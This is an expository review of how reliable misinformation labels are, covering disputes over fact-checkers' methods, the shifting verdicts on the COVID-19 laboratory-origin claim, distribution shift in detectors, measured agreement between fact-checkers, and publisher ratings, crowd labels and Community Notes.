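### The dispute over fact-checkers' methods

Political scientists have argued about whether fact-checkers deserve this kind of trust since Uscinski and Butler (2013) criticised fact-checking methods in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*. One complaint is that fact-checkers treat a statement containing several facts as a single fact. For example, "Unemployment has fallen for three years because of our reforms" combines a statistic with a claim about its cause, and readers can't tell from a rating of "half true" which half is true. Another is that fact-checkers rate predictions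 as accurate or inaccurate before the predicted events have happened. Uscinski and Butler trace both habits to an assumption that political facts are unambiguous and therefore not open to genuine debate.

Michelle Amazeen replied in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking* (2015) that the critics had chosen their evidence badly by including outlets that check facts only occasionally and without a consistent method. She said this was the same kind of selection error they accused fact-checkers of making. Amazeen also took agreement between fact-checkers as a sign of accuracy. Uscinski answered in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)* (2015) that shared political bias could explain the agreement just as easily, and that Amazeen had ignored the difference between verifiable facts and contestable claims about the future or about causes.

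Amazeen is right that an occasional newspaper column is poor evidence about organisations that check claims every day. But rating a forecast as false before its date has come is still a mistake, however rarely anyone does it.

Uscinski attributes agreement between fact-checkers to shared bias. On Goldman's analysis, shared bias makes their agreement worthless only if the second fact-checker is about as likely to agree with a mistaken "false" as with a correct one. This is quite plausible for a vague accusation against a politician they both dislike. It is much less plausible for a claim about how many votes a candidate received, because both would have to misread or misreport the same official count, which anyone can check.

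Uscinski and colleagues later extended the criticism to researchers who use other people's verdicts. They argue that appealing to "the science" or to fact-checkers still requires subjective judgements about which scientists are credible, what counts as a consensus and which fact-checkers to rely on. They make a similar point about experiments that measure how well the public can tell true headlines from false ones, where the scores partly reflect how closely participants' biases match those of whoever decided the correct answers. For the same reason, a detector's score partly reflects how closely its output matches its labellers' biases.

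They recommend that researchers examine how well their chosen fact-checkers and rating agencies perform, and sensibly suggest "epistemically suspect" as a more cautious term than "false" for information of doubtful quality. But they also say it may be impossible to prove a claim objectively false. That would make the first recommendation hard to follow, because assessing fact-checkers sometimes requires establishing the truth by other means.

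The evidence in this dispute shows that fact-checkers are fallible, but it does not show that their verdicts are arbitrary. A doctor who misdiagnoses one patient in twenty is still far more reliable than a coin toss. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who strongly emphasise the politics of fact-checking, say that their caution is not a relativist attack on expertise and that fact-checking can still be useful. *Anatomy of a Fact Check* (2017), an ethnographic study of professional fact-checkers, also resists the idea that political debate is too full of values for objective checking, and examines the practical methods that reporters use to assess a claim.

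Many of the claims labellers check are plain matters of record. A labeller may need to know whether a senator voted for a bill, whether a quotation appears in a speech, or whether a photograph is older than the storm it supposedly shows. The choice of source is hardly contestable in these cases, because competent people agree that the official roll call is a good guide to who voted. Sometimes the labeller can observe the fact directly by watching the speech.

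The argument that labels are contestable is therefore weak for matters of record, stronger for findings that only specialists can assess, and strongest for causal claims, forecasts and judgements that something is misleading. A dataset that groups all of these under "false" makes the labels look equally authoritative, although some deserve much more trust than others.

### How labels for the laboratory-origin claim changed

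The claim that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan, China, is the best-known case in which labellers changed their minds.

- **February 2020.** In a letter to *The Lancet*, 27 scientists condemned as conspiracy theories suggestions that the virus did not have a natural origin. One organiser, Peter Daszak, led a group that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The journal published a fuller statement of his interests in June 2021.
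- **The rest of 2020.** As Domínguez Hernández and colleagues recount, Western media widely dismissed the laboratory claim as a conspiracy theory and "fake news". In September, the US fact-checking site PolitiFact gave its lowest rating to a virologist's statement that the virus was man-made.
- **February 2021.** Facebook announced on 8 February that it would remove posts saying that the virus was man-made or manufactured. The next day, a joint team from the World Health Organization (WHO) and China called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely".
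- **March 2021.** The joint team repeated this judgement in its report, but the head of the WHO said that all hypotheses remained open.
- **May 2021.** Eighteen scientists argued in *Science* that investigators should take both natural and laboratory origins seriously. PolitiFact withdrew its verdict. On 26 May, President Biden ordered an intelligence review, and Facebook stopped removing the claim.
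- **August 2021.** Four US intelligence agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured natural exposure to an infected animal, with low confidence. One agency favoured a laboratory incident, with moderate confidence, and three were undecided.
- **2023 to January 2025.** The US Department of Energy and then the CIA came to favour a laboratory-related origin, both with low confidence.
- **June 2025.** A WHO advisory group concluded that the available evidence pointed towards animals. It could not rule out a laboratory incident, partly because China had not shared information that the group had requested.

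During the controversy, Facebook's automated system also labelled a news article critical of the WHO as misinformation. The company corrected the label after the outlet complained of censorship.

Much of the confusion arose because people used one label for several claims:

| Claim | Later official assessments |
|---|---|
| Someone developed the virus as a weapon | US intelligence agencies agree that this is false |
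| Scientists engineered the virus | Most US agencies doubted this in 2021, but with low confidence |
| A natural virus escaped through a research accident | Agencies disagree, mostly with low confidence |

A labeller who marked the weapon claim false in 2020 has little reason to change that label now. As worded, Facebook's rule covered the two claims in which somebody made the virus, but not the claim that a natural virus escaped. In public debate, though, people often treated all three as the same theory.

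The *Lancet* letter also shows why Goldman's tests matter. Its 27 signatories had not each investigated the origin of the virus, and a labeller who knew about Daszak's interests would have had a reason to look for other sources. Neither point shows that the signatories were wrong about the origin.

### Wrong, outdated and overconfident labels

The later assessments don't establish that the fact-checkers' answer was false, though people sometimes cite this case as proof that it was. A label can also be faulty for reasons other than being false.

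Some labels are wrong when the labeller gives them because they contradict evidence already available. The label on the article about the WHO seems to have been this kind of error, since Facebook corrected it without waiting for any discovery about the virus. A careful second check can catch such errors.

Other labels are justified at the time but need revision later. For much of the twentieth century, doctors attributed most stomach ulcers to stress and excess acid. A labeller following medical textbooks in 1975 would have marked "bacteria cause most stomach ulcers" as false. Research in the 1980s showed that the claim was largely right. The label had been wrong all along, but the labeller had used the evidence properly, and double-checking in 1975 would not have revealed the error. A label can also go out of date because the world changes. Niwa and colleagues correctly recorded the claim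 that ambulances in Japan normally cost money as "refuted", but that label would become wrong if Japan began to charge everyone for them. Dating the label would help with both kinds of change.

A labeller can also claim more certainty than the evidence allows. This was the main fault with labelling as "false", in 2020, the claim that the pandemic began with a research accident. Scientists who favoured a natural origin had reasons, including earlier outbreaks in which coronaviruses had passed from animals to people, but these justified "unlikely" at most. The "false" label would still be a mistake even if investigators one day found the infected animal that started the pandemic, just as a forecaster who announces a 100% chance of rain on weak evidence has made a mistake even if it rains.

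It is unfair to treat every revised verdict as an error, because some labellers followed the evidence they had. Others never had enough evidence for their label, and the fact that science changes does not excuse them.

### When a detector's training data no longer fit

After a verdict is revised, a trained classifier keeps what it learned from the old label until somebody retrains it. *Distribution shift* is computer scientists' term for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For a post *x* with label *y*, the shift can be in P(*x*) (how common different kinds of post are), in P(*y* | *x*) (how likely a given post is to receive a particular label), or in both.

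News constantly changes P(*x*), the distribution of inputs. A classifier trained in 2018 had seen no posts about COVID-19. Verhoeven and colleagues point out that expert labels are so expensive that training data will lag behind the news, so a useful detector has to generalize from old stories to new ones.

In the laboratory case, P(*y* | *x*) changed. The sentence "the virus may have escaped from a laboratory" did not change between May 2020 and May 2021, but by the later date many labellers would no longer have called it false. A classifier trained on the older labels could have learned to associate the words "Wuhan laboratory" with misinformation. Training it on more posts with the older labels would only have strengthened the association.

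Yee (2025), in *The limits of machine learning models of misinformation*, describes five kinds of distribution shift and is particularly concerned with those caused by changing informational standards. If misinformation is relative to a community's preferences, as Yee holds, labels can go out of date when those preferences change. For example, a community might begin to expect every health story to mention the absolute size of a risk. Stories it used to accept would then seem misleading, although neither the stories nor the scientific evidence had changed.

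Yee considers three responses. Developers could collect a larger but fixed training set, which would still reflect the standards of the time it was collected. They could use social engineering to fit people's standards to the model, which Yee rejects as unethical. Yee thinks the best option is dynamic sampling, in which developers keep gathering fresh judgements. Even so, Yee thinks values are so difficult to express in code and keep up to date that detectors are at most a kind of recommender system, not literally truth detectors.

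A recommender system predicts what people will like from what they and others have liked before, and a classifier learns in much the same way. A classifier trained on the Japanese claims would see only sentences and the labels people had given them, never an ambulance bill, so it would learn to predict the labels people would give.

A prediction that a viewer will enjoy a film succeeds completely if the viewer enjoys it. But when a detector correctly predicts that labellers will call a claim false, the labellers may still be wrong, and evidence such as an ambulance bill could prove it. The detector can still carry information about the truth if its labellers' judgements respond to the facts. Similarly, a cheap thermometer that a factory has adjusted to match a better one still measures temperature, because the better one responds to heat.

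Yee's conclusion is most convincing for labels such as "misleading", which depend partly on what readers want to know, and least convincing for claims that can be checked against records.

Language models weaken the argument about code as well. A developer can change the definition of misinformation in a prompt within minutes, without retraining, though somebody still has to decide whose definition to use. A detector that searches for evidence can also change its answer when new evidence appears, but it depends on the sources it finds, just as human labellers do. A system that searched the web in the summer of 2020 would have found many articles dismissing the laboratory claim. Unless its developers had made it check what the writers based their dismissals on, it could easily have counted the articles as independent evidence and answered "false".

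## How often do professional fact-checkers agree?

Many detectors learn from the verdicts of professional fact-checkers, so it matters whether two fact-checkers give the same claim the same rating. In most studies, they do about two-thirds of the time. Yet some researchers report near-perfect agreement, while others report a widespread lack of consistency.

### Published verdicts on the same claims

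The usual method is to find claims that two organisations have both checked and compare the ratings. *Checking how fact-checkers check* (Lim, 2018) did this for PolitiFact and the Washington Post's Fact Checker, which gives misleading statements between one and four "Pinocchios". Two people compared the titles of 1,178 PolitiFact checks and 325 Post checks of candidates in the 2016 US presidential election, and found 77 statements that both organisations had checked. *FACTors* (Altuncu, Başkent and colleagues, 2025), which reviews several such comparisons, reports that the verdicts agreed on 49 of the 77, or 64%. Agreement was fairly good for outright falsehoods and obvious truths but much weaker for intermediate ratings such as "half true" and "mostly false".

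Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, used software to match the claims, which let them cover 11,639 checks by Snopes, a site known for investigating internet rumours, and 10,710 by PolitiFact. The software found a PolitiFact match for 749 of the Snopes claims. The ratings were identical for 521 of these pairs (70%) and different for 228. The team then read the 228 pairs to find out why they differed:

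- In 98 pairs, Snopes had used a rating that PolitiFact's scale lacks, such as "miscaptioned" or "scam".
- In 59, the organisations had focused on different things. Both found that members of Congress had not given themselves a 21% pay rise, but PolitiFact chose "mostly false" over "false" because the budgets for lawmakers' offices had gone up.
- In 57, the claims were not really the same. The software had paired "five people died" during the 2021 Capitol riot with "only one person died" that day.
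- In 13, Snopes had rated a claim "unproven" and PolitiFact, at a different time, had rated it "false".
- In one, the verdicts contradicted each other. The politician Ben Carson had written that "anyone" caught in voter fraud should lose his citizenship. Snopes took this to mean immigrants and PolitiFact took it to mean any American, so they disagreed about a post that said Carson was talking about illegal immigrants.

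Lee and colleagues conclude that agreement is high because they found only one contradiction. That conclusion fairly describes what the fact-checkers believed, but reaching it requires reading the articles, and people who build datasets often collect only the ratings. After the team merged "true" with "mostly true" and "false" with "mostly false", the ratings still differed in 193 pairs. Even if these include all 57 mismatched pairs, a detector could receive two different labels for essentially the same claim in at least 136 cases, unless its builders sorted out Snopes's extra ratings by hand.

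The team did not read the 521 pairs with identical ratings in the same way, and some of those probably also involve different claims. The separate *Matching claims appendix* (2023) reports that only 75% of the matches the team's software made in Lim's data were real. Two unrelated claims can easily get the same rating because most fact-checks end in "false", so the 70% figure could be somewhat too high or too low.

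Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, took 513 statements from Donald Trump's first term that PolitiFact had rated "half true" or worse. They found 77.4% of them in the Washington Post's database of his 30,573 false or misleading statements. For the 109 statements rated on both scales, the correlation between the ratings was 0.45, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The two fact-checkers agreed almost completely on statements that PolitiFact had rated "pants on fire", its worst rating, but the number of Pinocchios the Post gave to "half true" statements looked almost random. For example, the Post gave four Pinocchios to Trump's boast that he had won awards for environmental protection, while PolitiFact called it half true because he had once received an award for donating land.

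The correlation would probably have been higher if the sample had included plainly true statements, on which the two organisations could also have agreed. Without them, it is also hard to test the team's conclusion that fact-checkers almost always agree on whether a statement is false. Their best evidence is that only one of the 64 statements that PolitiFact rated "true" or "mostly true" appeared in the Post's database. This is some evidence of agreement, because the Post tried to cover everything Trump said, but it could also have overlooked some of the statements.

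Lelo (2023), in *Assessing the consistency of fact-checking in political debates*, reached a much more negative conclusion about five Brazilian organisations that checked the 2022 presidential debates, finding a "widespread lack of consistency" and attributing it to conflicting methods and interpretations of the candidates' words. Yet Altuncu and colleagues counted an agreed verdict in 97 of the 142 overlapping checks (68%), almost the same share as the 70% of identical ratings in the study by Lee and colleagues.

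### Fact-checkers hired to rate the same articles

Researchers can also hire fact-checkers and give them all the same items. For *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) hired three through a freelancing site as a benchmark for crowds of laypeople. Each researched 207 news articles and labelled them "true", "misleading", "false" or "can't tell". Facebook supplied the articles, favouring those that its systems rated as likely to be false, that were spreading widely, or that concerned politics or health.

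The three fact-checkers all gave the same label to 102 of the 207 articles (49%), two of them agreed on 87, and all three differed on 18. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two labellers, was 0.38. On a finer accuracy score, the fact-checkers agreed less about political articles than about others. The research team had discussed the first 20 articles with them and found "real, reasoned disagreements" rather than carelessness.

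A second group of four journalists disagreed among themselves about as much. Their individual scores had an average correlation of 0.67, compared with 0.62 in the first group. The two groups' average scores correlated more strongly, at 0.81, because averaging cancels out some individual differences.

Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, needed labels for popular articles within a day or two of publication, when fact-checking organisations were unlikely to have covered them. They paid groups of six professionals $10 an article and used the most common answer as the label. The professionals had only three categories to choose from ("true", "false or misleading" and "could not determine"), but the kappa for their agreement was just 0.42.

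This affected the strength of their main finding, that people who search online about a false article become more likely to believe it. The team repeated the analysis using only the "false or misleading" labels that would have stayed the same if one fact-checker had changed their mind. The effect was in the same direction but no longer statistically significant in two of four experiments. Dropping articles also leaves less data, so weak labels may not fully explain the loss of significance.

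Kappas of about 0.4 seem to contradict the reports of high agreement between organisations. The raw percentages are much closer together:

| Study | What the researchers compared | Same rating |
|---|---|---|
| Lim | 77 statements checked by PolitiFact and the Post | 64% |
| Lelo | 142 overlapping checks by five Brazilian organisations | 68% |
| Lee and colleagues | 749 pairs of claims from Snopes and PolitiFact | 70% |
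| Allen and colleagues | 207 articles labelled by three hired fact-checkers | 63% |

The last figure is the average agreement between pairs of the three fact-checkers. Each unanimous article contributes three agreeing pairs and each two-to-one split contributes one, so the average is (102 × 3 + 87) / (207 × 3). The four percentages are not strictly comparable because the studies used different scales and kinds of item, but they suggest that much of the apparent conflict comes from how researchers count disagreements.

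### How merging categories changes the result

Suppose two fact-checkers rate the same 100 claims on PolitiFact's six-point scale. In this invented example, the rows are the first fact-checker's ratings, the columns are the second's, and each number is how many claims received that pair of ratings.

| | True | Mostly true | Half true | Mostly false | False | Pants on fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
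| **True** | 8 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mostly true** | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Half true** | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Mostly false** | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| **False** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| **Pants on fire** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 8 |

The ratings match for the 42 claims on the diagonal and differ by one step for the other 58. About 17% of the ratings would match by chance, so kappa is (0.42 − 0.17) / (1 − 0.17), or 0.30.

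If a researcher merges the three better ratings into "true" and the three worse ones into "false", the fact-checkers disagree only about the six claims that one of them called "half true" and the other "mostly false". Agreement rises to 94% and kappa to 0.88, although no rating has changed. If "half true" counts as false, agreement is 88% and kappa is 0.72. The researcher could also keep all six categories and use a weighted kappa, which penalises each disagreement by the square of the distance between the two ratings. The weighted kappa would be 0.90.

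Merging rating categories can also make disagreements look worse than they are. A draft of Lim's study reported that 14 of 70 statements had received "two completely opposite ratings", which led to headlines about fact-checkers who can't agree on what is true. Poynter (2017), a journalism institute that supports fact-checkers, pointed out that in no case had one organisation rated a statement entirely true and the other entirely false. Lim had cut each scale in half, so neighbouring ratings on either side of the cut, such as "mostly false" and "two Pinocchios", became opposites.

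Michelle Amazeen, who defended fact-checkers against Uscinski and Butler, had found much higher agreement in checks of campaign advertisements, but she had treated all degrees of inaccuracy as the same. She told Poynter she did this because the two scales don't match, and one Pinocchio doesn't consistently correspond to "mostly true". Fernández-Roldán, Elías and colleagues, in *Can we detect bias in political fact-checking?*, also find no clear rule for converting one organisation's scale into another's. Anyone who combines several organisations' verdicts in one dataset has to invent such a rule, and the choice of rule matters most for claims in the middle of the scale, where fact-checkers agree least.

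### Which claims get compared

Fact-checking organisations choose what to check and seldom choose the same claims. In a random sample of 100 PolitiFact checks of Trump, Markowitz and colleagues found that Snopes had covered eight of the statements and FactCheck.org, another US organisation, had covered 21. Altuncu and colleagues' dataset contains 118,112 claims from 39 organisations, and only about 6% of the claims were investigated by more than one organisation. Studies of published verdicts can't directly measure agreement on the rest.

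The sample of 100 contained no disagreements about truth or falsity, but FactCheck.org usually stops work on a claim that appears to be true. If its staff had believed a statement that PolitiFact rated false, they would probably have published nothing, and the disagreement would not have appeared in the data. Hired fact-checkers have to answer for every item, even if the answer is "can't tell", so their disagreements are easier to see.

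Fact-checkers also discuss verdicts before publishing them. Articles on Snopes and PolitiFact usually name one author, but Lee and colleagues note that both organisations describe the work as collaborative. A colleague can catch a mistake or talk a writer out of an eccentric rating before publication. By contrast, the three people Allen and colleagues hired worked alone after the first 20 articles.

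Fact-checking organisations can also read each other's work. In April 2021, Snopes rated as "unproven" a claim that the rapper DMX had been vaccinated against COVID-19 days before his heart attack. Three days later, PolitiFact cited the Snopes check but rated the claim "false". In other cases, reading a competitor's article could produce agreement that is not independent.

Kappa also depends on how evenly items are split between categories, so a kappa of 0.38 for articles selected by Facebook's systems isn't a general measure of how reliable fact-checkers are.

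Most of this research also concerns a handful of US organisations. Ryan (2026), in *Three times as many fact-checking projects stopped as started in 2025*, counted 437 active projects in June 2026 and reported that Glenn Kessler, a longtime fact-checker, had left the Post in July 2025.

### Disagreements about how strict to be

Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about why experts disagree, because they recorded the experts' reasons as well as their labels. Their benchmark, *NewsBench*, tests how well AI chatbots answer questions about politics and current events. Specialists with fact-checking experience took about 300 factual claims from chatbots' answers, searched for evidence and marked each claim true or false. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.39, compared with 0.47 on an earlier set of claims.

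The team deliberately chose the sample so that a fifth of the claims were unsupported, a higher share than in the full data. If each expert rejected about a fifth of the claims, an alpha of 0.39 means that two experts agreed on roughly 80% of the claims. The three fact-checkers hired by Allen and colleagues had almost the same chance-corrected score, with a raw agreement of 63% across four categories.

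The experts mostly disagreed about how strictly to apply the standard, and seldom about the facts. They were told to answer "false" only when evidence clearly contradicted a claim, and "true" when the matter was ambiguous. For example, one claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two experts could read the same government speeches and still disagree about whether they were enough to support "most".

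A similar difference in strictness could explain much of the weak agreement in the middle of fact-checkers' scales, since the choice between "half true" and "mostly false" depends largely on how much the fact-checker thinks an inaccuracy matters. Fernández-Roldán and colleagues studied 313 checks from Newtral, a Spanish fact-checking company, and interviewed seven journalists who had written nearly 70% of them. They concluded that the staff applied the company's protocol so loosely that the ratings reflected a series of individual journalistic decisions.

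Clearer rules can improve agreement. When Wilde and colleagues refined their guidelines for classifying the sources that chatbots cite, alpha rose from 0.74 to 0.82. Their experts also agreed much more about whether an answer was politically neutral (0.72) than about whether a claim was true, even though neutrality seems the more subjective question. The experts had a detailed flowchart for judging neutrality, but the team acknowledges that reasonable people could choose different criteria. The high alpha for neutrality is therefore evidence that the labels are reliable, but not that they are valid.

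### What agreement shows about correctness

Disagreement limits how accurate labellers can be. If every article has only one right label, at most two of three fact-checkers can be right when they split two to one, and at most one when all three differ. In the study by Allen and colleagues, all three fact-checkers agreed on 102 of 207 articles, two agreed on 87, and all three differed on 18. Their average accuracy could therefore be at most (102 × 3 + 87 × 2 + 18) / (207 × 3), or 80%. If they disagree only about how strict to be, more than one label may be defensible, and the 80% is then a limit on how closely the three could match any single set of labels.

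Agreement doesn't guarantee a minimum level of accuracy, since all three fact-checkers could have been wrong about the same articles. Independent agreement is still strong evidence that a label is correct. If two people make errors independently and are each right 90% of the time, they will agree on 82% of true-or-false claims, and only 1.2% of the labels they agree on will be wrong.

But suppose that for 5% of claims they both rely on the same faulty statistic and make the same mistake. They will then agree on 83% of claims instead of 82%, but the share of their agreed labels that are wrong will rise from 1.2% to 7.2%.

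Finding mistakes that fact-checkers share takes evidence other than their labels. Markowitz and his three co-authors each researched ten of Trump's statements without consulting any published fact-checks. All four agreed on eight, and on the other two, one of them thought the evidence was too ambiguous to call the statement false. The results supported the published verdicts, though ten statements is a very small sample.

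Wilde and colleagues built an automated judge, a language model that can search the web. A senior fact-checker then reviewed more than 200 claims that the judge had marked false and the experts had marked true. In 60% of these cases, the judge was right or had found a real ambiguity. The review covered only these disagreements, so this figure is not an error rate for the experts' labels in general. Some of the experts' mistakes were simple. For example, one answer stated that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired, and the experts marked this true although some were still in force.

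## Do publisher ratings, crowds or language models give firmer labels?

Professional fact-checking is slow and expensive, and two fact-checkers give the same claim different ratings about a third of the time. Many researchers therefore get labels by rating whole publishers, averaging laypeople's answers, or asking several language models and keeping the answers on which the models agree. These methods are cheaper, and each works well for some purposes. But none gives consistently more reliable labels for individual claims than professional fact-checking does, largely because people or models that agree often rely on the same sources or make the same mistakes.

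### How raters score publishers

Many publisher-level labels come from NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites, and Media Bias/Fact Check, a site with a small team of researchers and journalists. *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search* describes both scales. NewsGuard scores a site out of 100 on nine criteria, including whether it publishes false content, corrects its errors and separates news from opinion. A score below 60 marks the site as unreliable. Media Bias/Fact Check rates factual reporting on a ten-point scale where higher numbers are worse, and 7 or more means "low" or "very low".

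NewsGuard rates an outlet's habits, so its score doesn't estimate what share of the outlet's articles are true. A site that repeatedly publishes false content loses 22 of the 100 points, but it could still pass with 78. An accurate site can lose points for not naming its owner or writers.

Applying these ratings to individual articles assumes that outlets with better habits publish better articles. That is reasonable on average, but a rating is a noisy label for any one article. The *Chicago Tribune* has a NewsGuard score of 92% in the ratings collected for *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023). A publisher-level label would therefore mark its headline about the doctor who died after a vaccination as reliable, although many misinformation experts would call that headline misinformation. The opposite error is also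 common, because low-rated sites often reprint accurate articles from news agencies such as the Associated Press. Lin and colleagues accept that an outlet's articles are rarely, if ever, all of the same quality.

Shao and colleagues checked 50 articles, which gives some idea of how often a publisher's bad rating is wrong about an article. Two reviewers judged each article, and a third broke ties. The reviewers could verify 27% of the 44 articles that made a factual claim, but with so few articles, the true share could plausibly be from about 16% to 42%.

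The error rate also depends on how articles are sampled. Some of the most prolific sites copied large numbers of articles from elsewhere. When the team sampled by tweets, which gave popular sites more weight than prolific ones, the share of verifiable articles fell by half. The labels were therefore correct more often for the articles people shared than for everything the sites published. The reviewers examined only listed sites, so their results don't show how much misinformation the lists missed.

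### Why source lists differ when ratings correlate

The choice of list can change a study's conclusions. In *Higher Ground?*, Bozarth, Saraf and Budak (2020) paired each of five lists of fake-news sites with each of three lists of mainstream sites. They applied all 15 pairs to the same million or so tweets about Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump from December 2015 to the end of 2016. Fake news made up from less than 3% to more than 40% of the news shared, depending on the pair.

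Close to half of the 1,884 fake-news sites appeared on only one of the five lists, and 5.7% appeared on all of them. But most of the variation in the results came from sites whose factual accuracy the compilers considered "mixed". Without those sites, the estimates ranged from 1.3% to 20.1%. Mixed sites had a large effect because they were popular, averaging 700 to 2,400 tweets each, compared with 150 to 660 for mainstream outlets.

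With all 15 pairs of lists, fake news rose during the general election campaign, and fake-news sites gave more of their coverage to Clinton's email scandal than mainstream sites did. Other conclusions depended on the pair. For example, the share of fake news rose after campaign scandals with one pair and fell with another.

Lin and colleagues conclude that experts generally agree on the relative quality of news sites, which seems to be the opposite conclusion. They compared six sets of ratings that together cover 11,520 sites and found correlations between 0.32 and 0.86.

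Both findings can be true, because a correlation measures whether raters put sites in a similar order, while a list also depends on the cutoff its compiler chooses. The table shows some of the ratings that Lin and colleagues compared, on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Ad Fontes Media is another rating company. The last column comes from an earlier study in which professional fact-checkers rated 60 sites.

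| Site | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA Today | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Fox News | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Before It's News | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The order is almost the same in every column, but the sites that pass a fixed cutoff differ. If a researcher calls every site below 0.60 unreliable, as many do with NewsGuard's scores, USA Today and the *Chicago Tribune* pass on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. Fox News also passes on Ad Fontes Media's ratings, while only USA Today passes on the fact-checkers' ratings. Moving one outlet as large as Fox News across the cutoff could greatly change how much misinformation a study finds, much as the mixed sites did in 2016.

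The two studies also treat missing sites differently. A correlation uses only the sites both raters scored. When Bozarth and colleagues measured overlap, a site's absence from a list counted against agreement, even if the compiler had never looked at it. Treating absence as a judgement can mislabel sites. The fact-checkers scored whatdoesitmean.com at 0, but the Iffy index of unreliable sources doesn't list it, so Lin and colleagues had to record it as reliable when they converted the index into scores.

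The high correlations are good evidence that some outlets have better standards than others. But the six sets of ratings are not all independent, since the Iffy index draws on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. Lin and colleagues combined the ratings into a single score to reduce the influence of any one rater's bias, but they acknowledge that a bias shared by all the raters would remain.

Publisher-level labels are therefore most useful for comparing large numbers of posts, where some of the errors cancel out. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news*, a 2025 study of seven social media platforms, uses them this way. These labels are much less suited to testing whether a detector can judge an individual article, especially since a detector may learn to recognise the publishers.

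### How inconsistent people can make a reliable crowd

Allen and colleagues also tested whether laypeople could replace the fact-checkers they had hired. They recruited 1,128 Americans through Mechanical Turk, and each person rated 20 of the 207 articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. Half the participants also saw the publisher's name. The team averaged the ratings of small groups balanced between Democrats and Republicans.

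Ratings from groups of eight who saw the publisher's name had a correlation of 0.58 with the fact-checkers' average score. Without the name, groups needed 12 people to reach 0.57. Neither figure was significantly lower than 0.62, the average correlation between two fact-checkers. For groups of 22 who saw the name, the correlation rose to 0.66.

This comparison makes the crowd look better than it is, because the average of three fact-checkers' scores is less noisy than any one fact-checker's score and therefore easier to match. If a fourth fact-checker's scores correlated at 0.62 with those of each of the other three, they would correlate at about 0.72 with the average. So the crowds came close to matching a professional but fell slightly short, which is still impressive for people who did no research.

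The crowds did worse on articles that divided the fact-checkers. Groups of 26 could tell "true" articles from the rest with 82.6% accuracy when the fact-checkers had been unanimous, but 74.2% when they had not. Some of the extra errors may come from wrong labels, since the majority of a divided panel is less likely to be right. Either way, the experiment's evidence for crowd labels is weakest for the articles where professional labels are also weakest.

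Individual crowd workers are much less consistent than the averages suggest. In *Can The Crowd Identify Misinformation Objectively?*, Roitero, Soprano and colleagues (2020) asked workers to rate 180 statements by US and Australian politicians, with ten workers per statement on each of three rating scales. The workers looked for evidence with a search engine that hid the original fact-checks. Agreement among them was barely above chance (Krippendorff's alpha between 0.066 and 0.131). But when the researchers averaged the answers and merged neighbouring categories, the crowd separated true statements from false ones with good accuracy, though it was less accurate on statements in between.

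Averaging helps because it cancels out errors that differ from person to person. If *a* is the reliability of one worker's answer, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* answers:

reliability of the average = *k* × *a* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *a*)

When *a* is 0.1, roughly the level of agreement in this study, averaging ten answers gives a reliability of 0.53, and averaging a hundred gives 0.92.

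Errors that people share don't cancel out. A hundred Americans who all assume that an ambulance in Japan normally costs money would all give the same wrong answer. Crowds are therefore most useful when ordinary people know something relevant to the claim and make different mistakes, or when they can look up the answer.

Crowd workers can also rate several qualities of a statement instead of only assigning it a category. Soprano, Roitero and colleagues (2021), in *The Many Dimensions of Truthfulness*, had workers rate the same 180 statements for overall truthfulness and on seven qualities, including correctness, completeness and neutrality. The overall ratings agreed well with the experts' labels. Separate ratings could help a dataset builder distinguish false statements from accurate ones that leave out something important, a difference that a label such as "misinformation" does not record.

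### How Community Notes requires agreement across viewpoints

When anyone can join a crowd, one political side may outnumber the other. Twitter, now X, addressed this problem in Community Notes, which it launched in 2021 as Birdwatch. Users write notes explaining why a post is misleading, and other users rate whether each note is helpful. X shows beneath the post only notes that get enough support from raters who usually disagree with each other.

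The published algorithm does this by estimating four quantities from the history of ratings:

predicted rating = a constant + the rater's leniency + the note's helpfulness + (the rater's viewpoint × the note's viewpoint)

The last term accounts for support that comes from a shared viewpoint. The algorithm then rates the note by its helpfulness term, which reflects the remaining support.

For example, suppose 90 raters lean left and 10 lean right (the figures are invented and the calculation is simplified). All the left-leaning raters and one right-leaning rater find note A helpful, while 80% of each group find note B helpful. Note A wins a simple vote count, 91% to 80%. If the two groups count equally, however, note A's support drops to 55%, the average of 100% and 10%, while note B's stays at 80%.

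Community Notes publishes a note only when raters who usually disagree both find it helpful. This makes a published note harder to dismiss as one side's opinion, but it leaves most disputed posts without a label. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) examined 218,382 notes that users proposed on English-language posts between January 2023 and June 2024. Only 19,569 of them, or 9%, reached "helpful" status. Of the 1,011 notes proposed on Joe Biden's posts, 13 reached that status.

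A post without a successful note may be accurate, it may be false but divisive, or nobody may have rated its note yet. Using such posts as the "true" half of a dataset would mean treating a lack of agreement as evidence of accuracy.

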